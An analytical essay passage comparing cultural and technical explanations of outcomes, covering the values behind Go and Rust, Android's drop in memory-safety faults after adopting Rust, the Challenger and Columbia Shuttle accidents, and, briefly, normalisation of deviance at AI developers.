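### Languages as rankings of values

Bryan Cantrill turned observations like these into a general argument. He was chief technology officer of Joyent, the company behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. *Platform as reflection of values* (Cantrill, 2017) lists 24 qualities that people want from a software platform, including performance, security, simplicity and approachability. All of them are good, but they conflict, and a few usually take priority on each platform. Those core values attract people who share them, and the newcomers reinforce them. The argument has to be about the people who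 decide what goes into a platform, because the platform itself can't value anything.

Cantrill gave most of his examples in CoRecursive's *Software as a Reflection of Values*, a podcast interview. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system, put security above all else and accept almost any inconvenience for it. In C, performance comes first. In JavaScript, the priority is letting as many people as possible write software, so the language doesn't warn programmers when they misspell a variable's name. He found Go "strangely autocratic" because it imposes one layout on everybody's code, and he compared switching from JavaScript to Go with moving from Somalia to Turkmenistan. Rust appealed to him because its designers made it as approachable as they could without sacrificing rigour.

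Cantrill's most detailed case is a dispute over promises, which in JavaScript are placeholders for results that haven't arrived yet, such as a reply from another computer. Node's developers removed promises in 2010, but JavaScript programmers elsewhere used them and wanted them back. Cantrill objected that promises handle an expected failure, such as a lost connection, in the same way as a programmer's mistake. That makes it hard to stop the program when the mistake happens and save the evidence needed to find it. The project voted on a function that would make promises easier to use, with nine in favour, one against and four abstaining. Cantrill insists that neither side was wrong, because one cared more about convenience and compatibility and the other about finding faults.

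This is good evidence that priorities can decide a design when nobody disputes the technical facts, but it is weaker evidence for the influence of organisations. Joyent had spent years adding debugging tools to Node.js and still couldn't make its priorities prevail. Some developers split off in 2014, and Joyent handed the project to a foundation in 2015. Cantrill concluded that Node's values had probably always been those of JavaScript. Much of the influence here ran from technology to people, as Langdon Winner would have expected. JavaScript, which already existed, determined who joined and what their work had to be compatible with before they voted.

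Cantrill also observed that a community's values rarely change while the people stay the same. That fits Rust after Hoare left and the Bell Labs habits that Pike brought to Google.

### Where the two languages agree

If the cultures of Google and Mozilla had done most of the work, one would expect the languages to have little in common beyond the basics. In fact they share a good deal:

- The compiler checks types before the program runs and produces fast machine code.
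- Programmers don't normally release memory by hand.
- There is no inheritance. Programmers describe what a type can do, using interfaces in Go and traits in Rust.
- Functions return errors as ordinary values.
- Running many tasks at once was a concern from early on, and both languages started with lightweight tasks.
- Generic code can state which types it accepts, in Go's case since 2022.
- Official tools fetch libraries and format code.

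Shared technical problems explain some of this. By 2007, processors had several cores and much software ran across networks. Pike complained that programmers were working around the resulting problems in languages designed before those problems arose. Anyone designing a replacement for C++ would have had to think about concurrency, wherever they worked.

The lack of inheritance and exceptions is harder to explain this way, because Java has both and companies used it for the same kinds of server. The designers were probably responding to opinions that had spread through their profession, whose culture extends beyond Google and Mozilla. They also borrowed from other languages. Pike credits Modula-2 and Ada for Go's approach to dependencies, while Hoare mentions Erlang, ML and Sather among his models and says that Rust took its error-handling operator from Swift.

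Many of the differences also have technical explanations. An operating system provides memory to other programs, so it can't depend on a garbage collector in the ordinary way. A web server can usually tolerate a short pause for garbage collection. Cantrill (2018), in *Platform values, Rust, and the implications for system software*, adds that if this lowest layer lacks certain qualities, the whole system lacks them. Once Rust's developers had decided to compete with C++ at that layer, garbage collection was hardly an option. The organisation decided what Rust was for, and the technical requirements of that use then determined much of its design.

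Dart, another Google language, supports the same conclusion. Google announced it in 2011 as a language for programs in web browsers. Dart had inheritance, exceptions and generics, all of which Go's designers had left out. The two teams worked at the same company at the same time, but they were solving different problems and had different tastes.

### Explanations after the fact

Pike gave his talk five years after work on Go began, when the language was already frozen. He calls the story that its designers conceived Go during a 45-minute build an "origin myth". In an interview with Danny Kalev, he said the goal was comprehensibility. Redgate's *Rob Pike* gives the goal as combining the safety and speed of C++ and Java with the lightness and fun of Python. These accounts are compatible, but they emphasise the designers' tastes more than Google's shared code, and the finished language doesn't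 show which mattered most.

Cantrill's argument has the same problem. In *Lessons from Bryan Cantrill*, a collection of his remarks, he says that people often have to work out a platform's core values "after the fact". For example, in 2021, two decades after the language D appeared, a member of its community started a discussion called *What are D's values?* *Programming Languages and their Values* (2024) infers the values of Go, Rust and two newer languages from how they differ. Values inferred this way can help somebody choose a language, but they can't explain its features, because the features were the evidence for them.

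It is also too easy to find five core values that suit almost any language, because there are 42,504 ways to pick five from Cantrill's 24. A complete ranking published in advance would be much easier to prove wrong, since it would predict which value should win in each of 276 possible conflicts between two values.

Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's leading designers, tried to write down such a ranking in *Being Rusty* so that the project could use it in later decisions. His list begins with "Reliability above all" and ends with accessibility, but he later writes that accessibility ultimately trumps everything, including reliability. He presents the list as a draft and asks for counterexamples. Still, if someone who helped design Rust finds it this hard to say what comes first, outsiders' rankings deserve little confidence.

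Hoare recalls that the feature list on Rust's early website promised simple generics, type inference only for local variables, and a "structural" type system, which treats types as the same if they have the same parts. The project gave up all three, so in this case the founder's stated values were a poor guide to what the group would build.

An outsider who visited Google in 2007 might well have predicted that Go would have fast compilation, explicit dependencies and tools for changing code in bulk, but would have had little reason to predict message passing or the absence of inheritance. Nobody could have foreseen the rule that a name is visible outside its package only if it starts with a capital letter, since the designers struggled for over a year to decide how to mark visibility. The predictable features address problems caused by the size of Google's code, which is the least cultural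 part of the explanation.

Go and Rust therefore support a modest form of the imprint claim. When several designs would work, the choice depends on the people deciding, whose preferences may come from a previous employer or from the profession at large. Supporting the priority claim would require evidence on how often programs fail, and neither Pike nor Hoare offers any.

A culture's influence on a language can also outlast that culture. A company with careless habits that adopts Rust still gets a compiler that rejects most memory faults, unless its programmers bypass the checks. The priorities of Rust's developers are built into the design the company uses, whether or not anyone there shares them.

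## Memory safety in Android: a technical change that reduced faults

Google now writes much of the new low-level code in Android, its phone operating system, in Rust instead of C++, and it has published figures on what happened to memory-safety faults. These figures are probably the best evidence against the claim that culture shapes technology more than technical design does, because Google changed the language while keeping many of the same programmers. Memory safety is a property of a programming language or program that prevents the program from reading or writing memory it should not touch. Rust has this property, unlike C and C++, and so do Java and Kotlin, which Google uses for much of the rest of Android.

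### How Rust's compiler rejects a memory fault

Suppose a photo app loads a picture into memory, and another part of the app keeps the picture's address to draw a thumbnail. The user closes the picture, and the app releases the memory. The app then stores an incoming message in the same memory. If the thumbnail code uses the old address, it treats the message as a picture.

Programmers call this a use-after-free. It often crashes the app, but an attacker who controls the contents of the message can sometimes take over the program, because programs also keep the addresses of their own instructions in memory. A C++ compiler generally accepts the code, since each line is legal by itself.

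In Rust, the same mistake looks like this:

```rust
let photo = load("cat.jpg");
let thumbnail = &photo;
drop(photo);
draw(thumbnail);
```

Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, and the program releases the value when its owner is finished. On the first line, `photo` becomes the owner of the picture. The `&` on the second line means that `thumbnail` only borrows it. The borrowing lasts until the last use of the borrowed picture, on the fourth line. On the third line, `drop` takes ownership and releases the picture. Rust forbids this while the picture is still borrowed, so the compiler reports an error and produces no program. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the code compiles.

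Another rule allows a value to have either any number of borrowers that only read it or a single borrower that can change it. This catches faults in code that never explicitly releases memory. For example, a program might keep a reference to the first name in a list and then add another name. If the list has run out of room, it moves to a larger block of memory and releases the old one, leaving the reference pointing at released memory. Rust's compiler rejects code that adds a name while the reference is still in use.

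Rust's compiler can't catch every memory error before a program runs. If a running program tries to access the twelfth item in a ten-item list, Rust stops it. The crash is still a fault, but it is much less useful to an attacker than reading or overwriting memory beyond the end of the list. A careless programmer will see more error messages and crashes than a careful one, but still can't produce a use after free in ordinary Rust code.

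### Android's figures since 2019

Android's security bulletins list serious vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. Outside researchers report some of them for a reward, and Google's staff find others. Google (2022) used these bulletins to count memory faults from 2019 to 2022, and Google (2024) continued the series in a September post on its security blog. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) added the share of vulnerabilities that were memory faults in 2025. The last column below is calculated from the count and the share.

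| Year | Memory faults | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | About 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | About 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (scaled up from 27 by September) | 24% | About 115 |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% | – |

The number of memory faults in Android fell by 84% in five years. This is better evidence than their share of all vulnerabilities, which Google emphasises and compares with an industry norm of 70%. Part of the fall in the share came from a rise in other vulnerabilities, which roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. If there had still been only 70 of those in 2022, as in 2019, memory faults would have made up 55% of that year's total.

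Google says that apps mostly reach Android through Java code, where the faults tend to be errors of logic. That explains why such faults exist, but not why they doubled. Researchers may have looked harder at other code as memory faults became scarcer. The memory faults that disappeared were generally more serious than the other faults. In 2022, memory faults made up 36% of the vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely.

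Rust accounts for only part of the early fall. In Android 13, the first version in which most new code was memory-safe, Rust made up about 21% of the new code in C, C++ and Rust, so most of the new safe code must have been Java or Kotlin. During those years Google also introduced tools that detect memory faults in C++ or make them harder to exploit. Google warns that correlation doesn't mean causation, but adds that other projects with the same tools saw no comparable shift.

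It is hard to judge the trend from a single month. Google fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 216 in November (Cybernews, *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk*, 2026). The worst November flaw was a memory fault in C++ code that makes preview images, in a file with a 2017 copyright notice.

### Why old code matters less than it seems

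Memory faults fell sharply even though Google left most of its existing C and C++ in place, because people find and fix the faults in old code. If the average vulnerability survives for *λ* years, the density of vulnerabilities in code of age *t* is proportional to e^(−*t*/*λ*). Google's simulation uses a *λ* of 2.5 years, so new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. A study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4.

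New C++ therefore causes a much larger share of memory faults than its share of the code. In the simulation, the code base doubles every six years and programmers take ten years to switch to safe languages for new code. Memory faults fall sharply by the end, even though the total amount of unsafe code is still growing.

By the same formula, faults would also decline at a company that simply wrote less new code, but Android's programmers kept adding code throughout. According to Vander Stoep, Google's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ on net in the first three quarters of 2025.

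### Rust against C++ in the same company

Vander Stoep reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 for C and C++. These figures imply a 5,000-fold reduction, though Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x".

An estimate based on one fault is uncertain. By the usual statistical standard, the true average could be as high as 5.6, but Rust's fault density would still be about 900 times lower. The Rust code is also newer. New code has more faults per line, which counts against Rust, but people have had less time to find them. If nine in ten of the faults in Android's Rust are still undiscovered, the gap shrinks to a factor of 500.

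The C++ figure is a weaker point. When Google gave the same density in 2022, it was describing components such as media and Bluetooth, which handle data from strangers and are obvious targets. C++ that the same engineers write today, with better tools, might be several times safer, but it would have to be hundreds of times safer to close the gap.

The figures on everyday work come from a closer comparison, because Vander Stoep used recent changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages:

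- Rust changes needed about 20% fewer rounds of revision before colleagues accepted them.
- They spent about 25% less time in review.
- Developers had to roll back, or withdraw, medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

These measures cover all kinds of mistake, so they suggest that Rust's benefits extend beyond memory safety. However, nobody assigned the languages at random. If developers used Rust more for self-contained new components and C++ more for changes to complicated old ones, the C++ changes would have gone wrong more often anyway. Vander Stoep thinks Rust's review times improved between 2023 and 2024 because developers became more expert in the language. If he is right, part of the gap depends on their expertise. Comparing each developer's Rust changes with their own C++ changes would have removed some of these doubts. The doubts affect the density figures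 less, since differences between programmers are unlikely to produce a several-hundredfold gap.

### How much of the credit belongs to the organisation

Google's managers had to choose safer languages before the compiler could help prevent memory faults. They began to do so around 2019, and Google attributes the decision to the rising cost and complexity of managing these faults, which is an incentive more than a habit or shared belief.

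But Google had been trying to reduce these faults for years. *Secure by Design* (2024), a paper from the company's security engineers, dates the first report of a memory vulnerability to 1972 and says such faults persist despite substantial investment in making unsafe languages safer. One of Google's main methods was fuzzing, or feeding a program unexpected inputs to see whether it breaks. In an October 2024 post, Google credits its free fuzzing service with helping to find over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects. Yet teams needed "constant pressure" to run the tests and fix what they found, and fuzzing covered too little of the code. So although the managers' decision explains why the fall started when it did, it worked so much better than earlier decisions because of the languages.

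Rust's protection also has an exception that depends on people. An operating system has to control hardware and call old C code, which Rust's compiler can't check, so programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe` and take responsibility for its safety. About 4% of Android's Rust is in these blocks. Google has found one memory vulnerability in those 200,000 lines, compared with the roughly 200 they would have at the historical rate for its C and C++.

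The flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, which handles images. Google caught it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, which gives programs memory, would have made it impossible to exploit by turning it into a crash. A gap in the crash reports still slowed the response, so Google fixed the reports and started preparing extra training on unsafe code. Reviewers still need discipline, but they can concentrate it on a small part of the code. In Android's software for ultra-wideband radio, they had only two uses of `unsafe` to examine, and the extra attention helped them find a possible timing fault.

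Organisation matters more to whether a company adopts Rust. A phone's modem runs tens of megabytes of mostly secret code that its makers have built up over decades. Rewriting all of it is unrealistic in the near term, according to Jacobs in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, so Google replaced only the part that reads replies from the internet's address system. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) still expressed hope that other Android manufacturers would copy the change, while Apple had added a separate protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, to its phones. This is thin evidence about other firms, but Rust was available to all of them and they didn't all adopt it as quickly as Google did.

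Switching to memory-safe languages may come to take less work. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team used AI to translate an image library from C to Rust without making the library slower, although people still had to oversee the work.

Fixes also have to reach users. Cybernews reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer get security updates, so their owners will never receive the November fix. For memory faults, the Android evidence counts against the priority claim but not against the insufficiency claim.

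### When a technical fix works in any organisation

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy and the economics of innovation, proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008 for telling which problems have a technological fix. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, treats them as an answer to Alvin Weinberg's question of when technology can get round a social problem. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

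1. The technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly unambiguous criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccines with the teaching of reading. Vaccines work well even in what they call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system", because most of what prevents the disease is in the vaccine. No method of teaching reading has been as reliable, because much of the result depends on teachers, pupils and schools. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly contrasts vaccines with masks, whose benefit varies with their material and how people wear them.

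Rust is like a vaccine in this respect. Its compiler blocks the cause of the fault, engineers broadly agree on what counts as a memory fault, and Rust's developers can keep improving a compiler that runs the same checks at every company. Fuzzing is more like teaching reading, because its results depend on how persistently each team does it. So the first rule matters most for whether a fix will work equally well in a different organisation, though none of the rules ensures that the organisation will adopt it.

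Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no theory behind the work and no standard core to improve. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising approaches. In their formal version, experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule makes the overall score zero, so Volta's battery might well have been screened out.

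AI alignment does poorly on the first two rules. Rust's compiler can reject a use after free because its designers could define one exactly, in terms of which variable owns a value and when each borrow ends. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of when an AI system fails to pursue what its users intend. Users often haven't worked out what they want in cases they didn't foresee, and two users may want incompatible things. Developers can train a model to behave better on some examples and test it on others, but they have no equivalent of a compiler to prevent them from producing a misaligned model. They may also disagree about whether a given answer was a fault.

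Alignment does better on the third rule, since developers share broadly similar training methods and can improve them step by step. Some narrower faults are easier to define, such as an agent opening a network connection that its operator has forbidden. Sarewitz and Nelson say research on problems that don't meet the rules can continue, but its sponsors should present it as a long-term search for basic knowledge, with a significant chance of failure.

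## Challenger and Columbia: two accidents in one organisation

The Space Shuttle provides a rougher, unplanned version of the Android comparison, in which Google changed the programming language but kept many of the same programmers. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing seven astronauts, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA replaced the joint with a better design but kept much of its organisation. On 1 February 2003, it lost *Columbia* and another seven astronauts to a different technical fault, which NASA's managers had come to accept in much the same way as the faulty joint.

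### A joint that opened under pressure

Each of the Shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. The rim of one case fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, ran round the joint to close the gap between the metal surfaces. Putty shielded the rings from the flame. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty towards the first ring, and the air trapped between them to force that ring into the gap. The second ring was meant to seal the joint if the first didn't.

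The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that nothing in the Shuttle other than the booster joint contributed to the loss. The first sign of trouble came in 1977, when Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the joint, but the metal surfaces bent apart by as much as 1.3 mm. This meant that when a motor fired, the gap would widen in the fraction of a second when the rings had to fill it.

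Thiokol didn't expect this to cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he drafted two more memos that his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The 1978 memo warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure", and the Commission found no reply to either memo.

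A safer joint already existed. Thiokol had based its boosters on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, whose joints had only one O-ring. But in the Titan, the insulation of one case pressed tightly against the insulation of the next, so the ring didn't bear most of the pressure. In 1984, an engineer at another contractor told NASA that Titan rockets had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure.

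This comparison favours a technical explanation, although cost helped determine which design NASA got. NASA's selection board had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders for design and development. Officials chose it anyway because it was the cheapest, and they thought its technical weaknesses would be easy to correct.

### How NASA came to accept burnt rings

NASA and Thiokol had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, they calculated how much damage a ring could take. The table lists the main steps, taken from the Commission's history of the joint. Besides the joints between cases, each booster had a similar joint at its nozzle.

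| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 1.3 mm off a first ring | Did not raise it at the top-level review of the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damage to first rings in two joints | Accepted it, because a ring with a deeper cut had held in a laboratory |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot behind first rings, and heat damage to a second ring | Accepted Thiokol's view that this was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
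| April 1985 | A first ring at the nozzle had never sealed and had lost 4.3 mm; the second had lost 0.8 mm | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it each time |
| October 1985 | Soot behind first rings in two joints, on a warm day | Did not raise it at the top-level review of the next flight |

In 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 2.3 mm of a ring's rubber. A ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in a test, which left a margin of about 5%. Marshall therefore recorded that the damage need not delay launches, although the original design had not allowed for any burning. The ring that failed in April 1985 lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. The engineers explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and NASA kept flying with a stricter leak check.

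The leak check was part of the problem. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure, and the air then blew small holes in the putty. At ignition, hot gas jetted through those holes at the first ring. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between cases, but more than half of the flights after the pressure increase did. NASA and Thiokol knew this, but they kept the higher pressure because it let them check whether a ring could seal at all.

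Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July 1985. Officially, this meant that the Shuttle could not fly until somebody had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur, but Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The officials at the two levels above him didn't know that it existed.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a memo that a failure could cost lives. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a memo with "HELP!" and complained that colleagues were holding up the team that was supposed to fix the joint. In December, Thiokol nevertheless asked NASA to mark the problem as closed. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission that he did it because he was asked to.

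### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. The rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight. Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

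Thiokol's engineers therefore recommended, in a teleconference with NASA that evening, that no Shuttle fly with its rings colder than 53°F. The October flight weakened their evidence, because it had also left soot behind its rings, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, but when the others asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. According to testimony the Commission collected, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch.

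Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

Lund later explained the change of mind by saying, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe. The evidence was too thin to show that the joint would seal in the cold, so the usual rule would have kept the Shuttle on the ground. But Lund felt that NASA was requiring proof that the joint would leak, which nobody could provide either, and the Shuttle flew. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have met such a standard. Only one of the six joints between cases failed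 the next day, so any proof that all six would fail would have been wrong.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. That night, the participants compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. They left out the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings in the joints between cases, whereas all four flights at 63°F or below had them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest would be less than 1 in 200. Leaving out the undamaged flights was a mistake in analysis, and a colleague with some statistical training could have corrected it that evening without changing NASA's culture.

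Late that night, Mulloy and his manager telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle programme, about the ships waiting to recover the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings.

### Drift without a wrongdoer

According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to act. Feynman compared their reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the player more confident.

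The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the source of the term "normalisation of deviance". In her account, normalisation begins when equipment behaves in a way the design doesn't allow. Engineers investigate, find that the equipment can tolerate it, and recommend flying. The Shuttle comes back safely, which seems to confirm their analysis. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted rather than with the original design. Each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before, so everybody can follow the procedures and believe what they sign.

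The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) largely agrees with Vaughan. It objects to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because a player knows that death is likely. NASA's managers didn't think they were taking that kind of risk. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver that let the Shuttle fly without a reliable second ring, told the Commission that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

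Past flights supported that belief only weakly. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe launches in a row would still happen more than a third of the time. None of the 24 had taken place near freezing, so they provided almost no evidence about that morning.

Vaughan's account fits the managers better than the engineers. Ray objected from 1977 onwards, and by 1985 Boisjoly and Ebeling had not come to see burnt rings as normal. They lacked the authority to stop a launch, which is a matter of organisational structure. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. If so, a rule sending such disputes to Aldrich might have saved *Challenger* without changing anyone's beliefs. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer", which is a commercial incentive. *Challenger*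 is therefore good evidence that organisations matter, but weaker evidence about culture.

### Columbia: a new joint and another accepted fault

After the accident, NASA and Thiokol redesigned the joint, adding a metal lip to stop it from opening, a third O-ring, and heaters. The Shuttle flew another 110 times before it retired in 2011, and no booster joint failed. If the old joint had gone on failing once in every 25 flights, the chance of 110 flights without a failure would have been about 1%. NASA also became stricter about launching in the cold, so the new design may not be the only reason for this record, but the record is what one would expect from a successful technical fix.

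*Columbia* was lost because a piece of foam insulation broke off the Shuttle's large external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot air came through the hole and melted the aluminium inside.

Foam had broken off from the same place on about 10% of the flights for which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had visible evidence. The Shuttle's designers had predicted neither foam strikes nor burnt O-rings. But the Shuttle kept returning with no worse than damaged heat tiles, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance cost. In October 2002, the largest piece so far hit a booster. Managers gave this loss a lower status in the tracking system than earlier losses from that spot, and nobody tested what such a piece would do to the edge of a wing. During *Columbia*'s last flight,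 engineers worried about the strike, but managers decided it was no threat.

A reform that NASA made after *Challenger* even helped to hide the problem of foam strikes. NASA had begun to classify faults as "in-family" (within its experience) or "out-of-family", so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Foam strikes were considered in-family, so they got less attention.

The two accidents are mixed evidence for the priority claim, which holds that organisational differences explain more than technical ones. A better design ended one kind of failure, while the organisation let another develop. The Board also mentions faults that NASA handled well. When engineers found wiring malfunctions, or cracked metal balls in the supports of some pipes, they could see at once how these might destroy a Shuttle, and NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months. The same culture therefore produced caution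 in some cases and drift in others, depending partly on how clear the danger was.

Foam loss was also a harder technical problem than it looked. The Board concluded that NASA didn't fully understand why foam came off and had no qualified way to check it before flight without damaging it (Spaceflight Now, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*). Better managers could have tested the wing or stopped the flights, but better management could not by itself have fixed the foam.

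Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the Board's best-known sentence, that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The Board wrote "as much", not "more", so the sentence doesn't support the claim that culture matters more than design, though people often cite it for that. Even "as much" is hard to read as a measurement, because the accident needed both the foam strike and the years of decisions that let it happen. The sentence makes more sense as advice to put as much effort into reforming NASA as into repairing the tank.

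### What the word "culture" leaves out

The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, didn't always blame culture. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes Gehman as saying that the organisational cause was the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances", which mostly describes structure. The Board's list of causes also includes years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and changing political priorities, which are incentives by the definitions used here.

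The sociologist Susan Silbey, whose warning about "installing" a culture Kroll and colleagues repeat, objects to this use of the word. She argues that talk of safety culture draws attention to what employees believe and away from who controls the money and who can overrule whom. *Challenger* fits this criticism well. Boisjoly didn't need a course on safety awareness, but more time and staff for the team redesigning the joint might have helped a great deal. The years before *Columbia* fit it less well. The Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the memos Thiokol's engineers had written about the joint. People with the power to act mostly didn't see a danger, and the word "culture" is best suited to describing shared beliefs of that kind.

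### Do complex systems fail whatever the culture?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more pessimistic explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, even if its operators are careful. Backups may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact.

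The booster joint illustrates this well. The leak check was meant to prove that the seal worked, but it helped to burn the seal. Thiokol had lengthened the joint's metal rim to make room for the second O-ring, and the Commission found that this made the joint more likely to bend than the Titan's. The backup ring thus contributed to the movement that put both rings at risk. But Perrow's theory is mainly about accidents that nobody could have foreseen, and Ray described this one nine years in advance.

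Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and the ones they studied included US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, crews train constantly and several people watch the same hazard. A junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing, a power Boisjoly did not have over the Challenger launch.

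These researchers chose only organisations with good records, though, which leaves the same gap as studying only disasters. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, also showed that a good record can mislead. No American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, but when Sagan searched the archives he found a series of close calls. The Columbia Board consulted researchers from this tradition and also cited Perrow and Sagan. Case studies can't settle the dispute between the two sides, because that requires comparing accident rates across organisations that run similar technology in different ways.

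### Can a survey detect a bad safety culture?

Researchers have tried to get closer to such a comparison with questionnaires that ask staff, for example, whether managers put deadlines before safety. They call the staff's shared view the workplace's safety climate. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that workplaces with a worse climate had more injuries, but that past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably think less of their employer's attitude to safety, so part of the correlation comes from the effect of accidents on culture.

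Most of those studies concern injuries to individual workers, such as falls, not disasters. A 2014 study by Stephanie Morrow and colleagues is closer to the Shuttle. They compared a staff survey at US nuclear power plants with the plants' performance records, and found that plants with better survey results tended to do better on several measures. The measures covered lesser problems, such as unplanned shutdowns, because none of the plants had had a meltdown. A well-funded plant may have both happier staff and newer equipment, so the correlation doesn't show that improving a plant's culture would improve its performance.

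If Vaughan is right, a high score on a safety questionnaire may mean either that an organisation is safe or that its staff have come to see a danger as normal, since such staff will honestly answer that their organisation takes safety seriously. A survey in late 1985 might have picked up the alarm of a few engineers at Thiokol, but Weeks would presumably have given the boosters a good report. Even after *Columbia* broke up, the manager of the Shuttle programme told reporters that his colleagues had been "comfortable" with their assessments of foam.

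### From NASA to AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They examine the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the *Challenger* accident, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They identify four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, and find the same mechanisms at AI companies.

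| Mechanism | How it leads to failure | What Barkett and colleagues point to in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove their case | Competition between companies, and between the US and China |
| False assurance from success | People take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Good test scores and uneventful releases |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings don't reach the people who decide | Safety researchers who resigned, saying that products came first |
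| Weakened oversight | Regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate | Developers that write, run and enforce their own safety rules |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. NASA's case shows that this is possible, since the O-rings went through repeated flight reviews. The researchers concede that AI developers think and write about such dangers far more than NASA did, but argue that awareness is not enough while the structure stays the same. Boisjoly's memos support that argument.

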